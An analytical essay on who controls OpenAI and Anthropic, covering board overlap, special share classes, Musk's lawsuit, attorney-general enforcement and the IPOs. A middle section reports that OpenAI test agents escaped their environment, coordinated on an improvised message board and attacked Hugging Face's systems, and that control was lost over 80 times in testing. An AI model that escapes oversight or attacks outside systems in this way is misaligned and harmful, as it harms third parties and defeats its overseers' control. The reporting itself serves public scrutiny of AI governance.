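| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The July appointees were David Vélez, who founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. Both joined the boards of the Foundation and the company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

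Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation the two separate directors that Delaware had asked for. California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. That most naturally means someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI had also written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. Moving a sitting director would have left one fewer person on both boards, but a newcomer has no past decisions at the company to defend.

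No outsider has a say in who becomes a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. Under its 2016 bylaws, the directors elected one another, and California's memorandum has no rule about who should choose them. Altman is one of the 11 directors, so he can vote on who joins the board that appoints the people who can dismiss him.

Someone on both boards has to weigh the stockholders' financial interests against the mission on the company's board, but serve only the mission on the Foundation's. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of these directors end up loyal to the company, the Foundation's power over appointments means almost nothing. The Class N stock would then mainly protect the sitting directors from big shareholders such as Microsoft, much as a founder's special votes protect the founder. OpenAI's history gives this some support, because OpenAI first considered special votes when it wanted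 to keep Musk out.

Ellen Aprill, one of the three scholars who analysed the old structure, has a similar concern. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects more than the earlier proposals did, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI answers that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and the company's commercial success together. It also agreed to yearly training for them on their separate duties. The argument for sharing directors has some force, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 misjudged how the staff would react, and a Foundation board with no members inside the company might know even less. But a shared board is weakest when the company's own directors have made a mistake, because they would have to overrule or remove themselves. Kolter's position shows that someone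 can see the company's information without joining its board, so OpenAI could have more separate directors without losing much knowledge of the company.

The critics also question the directors' business interests. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, which rules out employees and managers, but the company's board decides whether any other relationship compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only employee on the board, so it easily meets the rule on employees and managers. However, Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Taylor, who chairs both boards, defended the choice by citing their experience using technology to change financial services, Dina reports. That experience is a good reason to put them on the company's board, but it doesn't explain why they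 also belong on the board of the charity that supervises the company.

Dismissing Altman may also be harder now. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness at the trial. In his reading, dismissing the chief executive now requires two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, when it used to require only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. With eight such directors, dismissal would need six votes, so any three could block it.

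The Foundation could get round this. If its board decides by simple majority, six of its 11 directors could replace the company directors who supported Altman, and the new directors could then dismiss him. Kolter and Christiano would need only four of the eight directors whose votes the bylaws count. But this would take two steps and probably some days, and the situation could change quickly in that time, as it did over a weekend in 2023.

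### Who made the safety decisions in 2026?

The day after the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the company. The best evidence against this is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that nobody had pushed back.

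So the committee does more than approve whatever reaches it, but few details are public about which models it delayed or why. And because management accepted the delays without resisting, the delays don't show what would happen if Altman thought the committee was wrong and a rival was about to release a better model.

A more serious challenge came that summer. Not For Private Gain reconstructs how AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

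The agents then got back onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

OpenAI's employees made all the known decisions to keep testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. It would have had the authority to step in, because it oversees the development of models as well as their release. But Kolter has a right to the information that the company's directors receive, so if managers didn't tell the directors about the message board, they didn't have to tell him either. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which couldn't stop a model that escaped before OpenAI had released it.

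OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. In August the company also paused some training and testing, after a preliminary finding that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain describes the pause and the restart as the company's decisions and doesn't mention an order from the committee. On this evidence, management made the main safety decisions that summer and the committee reviewed them afterwards. The committee may have pressed for the pause in private, since outsiders learned of its earlier requests for delays only because Kolter had to testify.

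The committee also consists entirely of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but it still had no chief executive. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. Taylor replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

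Taylor's answer is reasonable about research, since a supervisor does not need its own laboratory, but it leaves out the supervisory job that the attorneys general had insisted the Foundation keep. Kolter's committee would need at least a few full-time people who could read test results and ask awkward questions before a problem reached the board. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the California Attorney General's memorandum leaves the decision to the Foundation's board, so the board can get the committee more help if it needs it.

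### What a stock-market listing would change

Altman said on the day of the restructuring that OpenAI would probably have to go public to raise the money it needed. OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported in July that the listing could happen as soon as 2027.

Selling ordinary shares to the public would not affect the Class N stock. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. They mean this as a warning to investors, who would be buying into a company controlled by a charity that must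 put its mission ahead of the share price, but it should reassure anyone who cares mainly about the mission.

However, selling shares would make the Foundation's directors easier to remove. The Foundation would probably have to sell some to raise the $25 billion it has promised to spend on health and on protecting society against the risks of AI. Removing a director takes two-thirds of all votes. While the Foundation holds 26%, the other stockholders need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach that threshold. If the Foundation held 5%, they would need about 70%. They still could not remove more than a third of the board in a year, or choose the replacements.

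A listing could also make the company easier for outsiders to judge. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because the law requires it to publish little. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose far more about its directors, its largest owners and the risks it faces. Aguilar and Bracy want American regulators to delay the listing until OpenAI has fully explained the risks of its structure. They are worried because the regulators have proposed requiring less disclosure from the most valuable companies.

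However, everyone involved would see how each decision affected the share price. If the committee halted a release, the shares might fall within minutes, and thousands of employees could lose savings. By comparison, the staff in 2023 had one planned share sale at risk.

The coalition Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing. The coalition has also asked about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, because OpenAI has not made it clear whether its contribution would come out of the Foundation's shares.

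Founders also often obtain shares with extra votes when their company goes public. When Musk's rocket company SpaceX prepared to list, it gave him shares with ten votes each, and Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* asks whether OpenAI will do something similar. It does not report a plan to do so, and Altman reportedly took no equity in the restructuring. If he wanted shares with extra votes in electing directors, the Foundation would have to approve them in writing, and he would have an obvious conflict of interest as one of the Foundation's directors. The attorneys general would get 21 days' notice if the new shares reduced the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Shares with extra votes on everything except electing directors could be harder to catch, and those votes might still count towards the two-thirds needed to remove a director.

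## Who can take those in control to court?

If OpenAI's directors ignored its mission, very few people could ask a court to stop them. Courts hear a case only from someone with standing, a legally recognised interest in the dispute. It is mainly state attorneys general who have standing to sue a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, while stockholders need to own enough shares to sue a public benefit corporation, and no one else can. Elon Musk sued as a donor and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

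### Who has standing?

The OpenAI Foundation exists to benefit all of humanity, so anyone could claim that a bad decision had harmed them. If everyone could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers, and anyone who disliked its choices could keep it in court for years. States therefore give the job of suing to their attorneys general, who act for the public as a whole. An attorney general can ask a court to forbid a transaction, order the return of misused assets to the charity or remove its directors.

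California once let only its attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. The court still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained this history in the January 2026 ruling that sent Musk's case to trial, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

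A California statute lets a nonprofit's current directors and officers sue. It also lets the attorney general authorise a private person, called a "relator", to sue. In its motion to end Musk's case before trial, OpenAI argued that the statute does not cover past directors. If that is right, the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 would have had to sue before they left the board. OpenAI also argued that the statute does not apply to its nonprofit, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California had refused Musk's request to be made a relator.

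A donor has the best chance if the gift came with specific conditions. In a 2005 case that Gonzalez Rogers relied on, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, and the money was to go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the terms. UCLA failed to hire a qualified professor, and the court let the donor sue. OpenAI's lawyers thought the donor could sue only because the donor had kept a right to redirect the money. Gonzalez Rogers thought donors had a broader right to enforce the purpose of their gifts.

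The Delaware Code lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of those affected. Alone or together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $852 billion valuation in Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a 2% stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm is worth about $17 billion. After a listing, an investor with $2 million in shares could sue. Anthropic is already listed and has no parent charity for an attorney general to protect, so its stockholders matter more as enforcers.

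Stockholders could ask a court to block a decision or make the directors compensate the company. But directors have wide discretion, and a stockholder can complain that they gave the mission too much weight as easily as too little. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough shares to sue on behalf of the mission, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board it would be suing.

### Musk's two claims

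Musk first sued in a state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court on 5 August. He made 26 claims, and the judge dismissed half of them before trial. He later gave up others, including fraud, which he dropped two days before jury selection according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Two claims remained at trial.

The first claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a donor who meant to create it, and whoever holds the property must use it for that purpose. Bloomberg reported that Musk said he had attached two terms to the roughly $38 million he gave, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had kept gains that in fairness they should give up.

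Musk's damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives a higher figure in its title and reports that he also wanted the for-profit structure undone. He sought the removal of Altman and Brockman as well, according to *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (The Decoder, 2026).

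By the trial, Musk was asking for the money to go to OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI's company had paid all $134 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake in it would have lost about $35 billion in value, leaving the Foundation with a net gain of about $99 billion. The payment would have made the Foundation much richer, but only the other two remedies would have changed who controlled the company.

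OpenAI's main defence was that Musk's donations had no conditions. Its tax filings reported no restricted gifts, and Musk had access to them but did not object. OpenAI said the only conditions his lawyers could identify were the public commitments in its own founding documents, which apply to every donation. Musk had also given the money through intermediaries: a charity linked to Y Combinator, and funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity that legally owned the money once he paid it in.

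Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. In a separate Fortune (2025) article, Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, compared donors to parents, who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. Unlike a grown child, a charity has a legal duty to follow its stated purpose, but it was unclear whether a donor could enforce that duty.

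The judge let the case go to trial because she did not think the intermediaries had ended Musk's right to sue and because the evidence about his conditions was unclear. Some of that evidence helped Musk. In March 2018 Microsoft's Kevin Scott read about OpenAI's commercial plans and wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

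### Too late

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims had been filed too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

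Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, report that the jury found he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, exactly three years before he filed. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits. The January ruling sets out most of the relevant events:

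| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion, with a right to as much as $20 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests $2 billion more, with a right to as much as $12 billion |
| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for Musk's claims |
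| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, with a right to as much as $60 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk's comment of September 2020 is strong evidence for the jury's finding, because in it he made much the same complaint as in his lawsuit. The 2023 deal was much larger, but Microsoft's cap was six times its investment, the same multiple as in 2021 and lower than in 2019. The 2023 cap was looser because it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years.

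However, the judge had seen no evidence that Altman told Musk about the details of the profit cap or about OpenAI's transfer of "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property to the for-profit. A donor might reasonably have thought in 2020 that the charity still owned what his donations had funded.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive", saying it showed that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical. Savitt's claim goes further than the verdict, which settled what Musk knew and when, but not why he waited. It also didn't decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

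Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. As far as is publicly known, that court has not ruled. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. Even if Musk won, the case would probably return to the trial court to decide the claims themselves.

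The court never decided whether anyone had looted a charity, so Musk's case against OpenAI does not create a precedent for looting one. Musk says he is appealing because it creates "a precedent to loot charities", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The court also did not decide whether a general mission statement is specific enough for a donor to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers's view that donors have standing in California could persuade the state's own courts, but it does not bind them.

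MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes briefs filed during the trial, in which Musk argued that he could sue under a state law on charitable fundraising because OpenAI had solicited his gifts. OpenAI had argued before the trial that only the attorney general can enforce that law, and that the law covers appeals to the public, not to a charity's own members, such as Musk.

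### Should a rival be the enforcer?

Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, which gave him a reason to pursue OpenAI that an ordinary donor would not have had, and he could afford years of litigation. His motives as a rival don't make the evidence from his lawsuit less accurate, and without the suit the public would probably not have seen Brockman's journal or heard Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, documents from the case also revealed business ties between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders had personal stakes.

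But a competitor benefits from the lawsuit even if the charity doesn't. Undoing OpenAI's structure and removing its two top leaders would have helped xAI whether or not it helped humanity. A competitor can also choose when to sue, and might drop a good case in return for a private deal. While the lawsuit was under way, Musk tried to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion, which would have given him control of the organisation he said he was protecting for the public.

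Musk's request that the damages go to the charity solved only part of this problem, because he would still have gained from a weaker competitor. A rival is therefore much more useful for uncovering evidence than for choosing the remedy. Relator status could have separated these roles, with Musk paying for the case and the state supervising it. California refused to grant it, which left him suing in his own name.

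### Attorneys general at the negotiating table

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used the threat of legal action to get OpenAI to change its plans. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an 18-month investigation and "extensive negotiations" that produced concessions on charitable assets and safety. Musk's federal case took 21 months to reach a verdict and won him no remedy, but it may have helped the states. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring, but said that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance would "certainly tip" towards him. Two months later OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

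Negotiation has other advantages over suing. A state that sues might lose, and a judge might not order terms as detailed as letting the safety committee's chair attend the company's board meetings. The states also had the most leverage before the restructuring closed. Undoing it after a stock-market listing would hurt thousands of people who bought shares in good faith.

The disadvantage is that nobody had to testify in public, and the states never got a ruling on whether OpenAI's original plan was lawful. Attorneys general also have interests of their own. The concessions Bonta obtained from OpenAI included a commitment to stay in California, which is good for the state's economy but has little to do with whether AGI benefits humanity.

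California did sue a year later over the escape of OpenAI's AI agents and their attack on Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta filed the case on 16 November and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

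Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than charity law. He therefore needs to show that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public, but does not have to prove why its directors acted as they did. However, any penalty the Foundation pays will come out of charitable money.

### What would prove a breach of the mission?

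OpenAI has promised that its directors will consider only the mission in safety decisions. To enforce that promise, California would first have to show that a particular decision was about safety or security. The unpublished contract on the safety committee's powers might help show this. The promise also covers directors, but employees made the known decisions to keep testing before the attack. The state would need evidence that the directors knew of the warning signs or failed to make sure someone would tell them.

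The state would then have to prove what the directors considered. Minutes recording that a delay would cost $10 billion would be powerful evidence, but directors with good lawyers are unlikely to write that down. The state would probably need emails, early drafts and testimony under oath, the kind of material Musk's lawyers obtained about the events of 2017.

Conflicts of interest could be easier to prove. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed it about two months after its agreement with California, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Such a contract can be lawful if directors without a stake approve it and the price is fair. Bonta's office could check both conditions from the shareholdings, the record of the vote and competing offers, without guessing at anyone's motives.

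A breach of a published safety policy may be simpler still. OpenAI issued its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and can be penalized for not following the framework. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the framework mostly covers models that outsiders use, so it may not cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack.

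An attorney general can demand documents that stockholders and campaigners never see. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces such a demand, which Bonta made at the end of September, before he had sued anyone. OpenAI has since told his office that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

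Even so, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Messages to outsiders could not show what the directors knew before the attack. To show that, the state would need the company's internal incident reports, its board papers and whatever it sent to Kolter's committee.

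## How is control of Anthropic divided, and what happens as its founders leave?

A trust and seven founders share control of Anthropic. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, and the founders together cast 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else stockholders decide. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or choose the trustees. The founders' majority ends only after at least five of the seven have gone, and the trust would then be the most powerful body in the company.

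The trust dates from 2023, but the founders' special votes are new. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing the votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. By September, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic published the terms in its IPO prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

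### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus, describes the company's structure as "novel". The company has five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits or value.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
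| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | None | Limited matters only |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. When all seven agree, they cast about 55% of the general vote, combining the 50.1% from Class F with about a tenth of the rest. After giving away the 80% of their shares they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still cast about 51% of the vote. Class F carries 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company sells. Without this protection, the founder of Beacon, the invented company,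 lost the majority when Beacon sold 100 new shares.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to ordinary investors, their votes would reduce other Class A holders' share of the vote but not the founders'. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, but gave the fund no say in how Anthropic is run.

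Partners without votes can still have a lot of influence. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance part of the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock at the listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google bought about $10 billion, and if Anthropic meets certain conditions, it can ask Google for another $10 billion. Google can tie funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). So if Anthropic's directors delayed a model for safety reasons, the company might miss a target and lose money it had counted on.

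The listing has eased this pressure for now. Zinner reports that Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion from the share sales. But Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, and he expects it to need more.

Whether someone counts as a founder or an employee decides which special stock they can have. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, and the company often calls him a co-founder. But he is not a member of the Founder LLC and will have no part in voting its share, according to a footnote in the prospectus. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the seven members: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Because the prospectus does not count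 Mann among the co-founders, he should be eligible for Class E like any other employee.

### Three votes

When one of the trust's seats on the board falls vacant, the trustees choose a director and elect them with their one Class T share. Nobody else has a vote, so the founders and public investors could not block the candidate even if they were all opposed. The trustees can also remove the directors they have elected, so a director who ignored their concerns could lose the seat.

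If the founders agree on a candidate for any other seat, they decide the election, because Class F alone outvotes all of Class A by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders also help choose the candidates. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this, but it exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's majority on the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder who is also its president and board chair, on the nominating committee.

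The third vote would be to change or end the trust's powers, and the rules for it have changed more than once. From September 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, stockholders needed either 75% of the voting power or majorities of both the founders' stock and investors' preferred stock. The 75% threshold rose to 85% in November 2025.

These figures predate the listing. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reviewed the new version and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret at the time. Anthropic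 published that agreement three weeks later as an exhibit to the prospectus.

Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that under the new structure the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees." If so, this must be one of the limited matters on which Class E votes. His summary gives no percentage, and the outcome depends on the form of the rule. If the old 85% threshold still applied to the general vote, the founders would need another 34.9 points beyond their 50.1%. That is about 70% of the Class A votes, so public investors could preserve the trust's powers. But if Class F and Class E each had to approve as separate classes, the founders and most of the employees could end those powers even if every outside investor objected. Mowshowitz's description fits separate approvals better, because he mentions employees and not investors.

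Under either version, the founders need someone else's help to abolish the trust. This limit matters because a bare majority of the general vote would have let them do it alone the day after the listing.

### The trust and its members

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, traces it to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful. Stockholders, who mostly want profit, elect the directors of an ordinary company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to "fine-tune" this by letting five people with no financial interest in the company choose some of the directors. The share they choose was to grow over time to a majority of the board.

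Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no such beneficiaries. The original trust agreement instead gave the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Enforcement was therefore largely up to the people the trustees were supposed to check.

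Four of the five trustee seats were filled when Anthropic listed. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in mid-2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined that October, a few weeks before the listing. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put more pressure on the whole structure.

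Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit do. A one-year term makes it easy to drop a trustee who performs badly, but also one who keeps disagreeing with the others. The membership has turned over quickly. Anthropic announced that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who had served since the start, were leaving as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. By October 2026 Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee either, and two of the four who remained had served for less than six months. New trustees can bring fresh judgment, but until they learn how a lab works, they depend on what its managers tell them.

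Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects to Fontaine's appointment as a trustee, which it interprets as a sign that Anthropic is growing closer to the US national-security establishment. Fontaine is also the North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private club of officials, executives and academics. Anthropic is at least open about wanting national-security experience, since its prospectus lists it among the trustees' intended fields of expertise.

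The same list begins with AI safety, but none of the four trustees became known for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". I think this is the more serious complaint. Bernanke knows a great deal about running an institution in a crisis, but if Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was hiding its abilities, he would need somebody to explain the evidence. The trustees could hire advisers or fill the vacant seat with a safety researcher.

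### What the trustees know and what they have done

Under the charter that applied before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. This notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors. But both examples are transfers, and a decision to cut short a new model's testing would not obviously count as one. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, has a broader right to information.

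The directors that the trustees choose may informally tell them much more. The trust had chosen three of the directors serving in October 2026: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee.

Choosing directors is also the main thing the trust is publicly known to have done, and it has not always done so promptly. In early October the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the other three. The trust had therefore gone more than four months without using its right to a majority. With three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, the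 board could tie, and the charter let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The six directors may never have split along these lines, and a trust searching carefully for a good candidate could reasonably take a few months. But the timing was poor, because Anthropic drew up the plan for founder control during those months.

The trustees also wrote the closing commentary in the company's 2026 Public Benefit Report. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. None of this shows whether the trust has ever changed a decision about a model. It may have done so in private, as OpenAI's safety committee did before Kolter's testimony made that public. Anthropic's trustees have not testified under oath.

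### Can the trust stop the founders?

Anthropic's founders will control the general vote, but that vote doesn't elect most of the board, which weakens the reading of the prospectus that the founders run the company. Wise (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one will be able to outvote Dario Amodei and the other six, which is right about the general vote.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised an older objection that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms nobody outside the company had seen. Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company has partly answered this objection by publishing the trust agreement. Investors were the main worry at the time, but the company has since made its founders and employees the people most able to overrule the trust.

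Anthropic justifies trusting its founders by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft prospectus quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). That may well be true of these seven people today, but almost any company's founders would believe the same about themselves, and Brockman and Sutskever did not find it a good enough reason to give Musk control in 2017. Anthropic's founders have accepted two limits that Musk's plan lacked: no single founder has a majority, and outsiders elect most of the directors.

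If the trustees believed that Dario Amodei was hiding dangerous test results, the trust's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, assuming the board has seven seats and the trust has filled all four of its own. If one of those four refused, the trustees could replace that director. The founders could not prevent this with Class F alone, because it has no vote on the trust's seats. On paper, the trust has much more power to dismiss a chief executive than OpenAI's foundation does, because a dismissal there may now need two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors.

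But the founders could then turn to Anthropic's employees, who could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees could also help the founders legally take away the trust's powers. If most of them sided with the founders, the trustees would lose the dispute and their right to choose directors.

Perhaps employees are the right people to settle such a dispute. They know the company better than any trustee, and many joined because of its mission. Requiring their consent to abolish the trust also stops the founders from doing so just because it has become a nuisance. According to Rijo, employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival. If that is the only way to lose it, managers could not take away a critic's vote by firing them.

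On the other hand, many employees own ordinary shares as well, so they would lose money if a dispute with the trust lowered the share price. They would also be voting on whether to support their bosses, who would presumably still work there. A secret ballot would help with the second problem.

Delaware companies normally need the board's approval to change their charters, and the trust elects most of the board. To overrule a trust determined to resist, the founders would need a route that did not depend on the directors it elects. A slow process would give the trustees weeks to present their evidence to the staff, but a fast vote could be over before most employees knew what the dispute was about, as happened with the staff letter at OpenAI.

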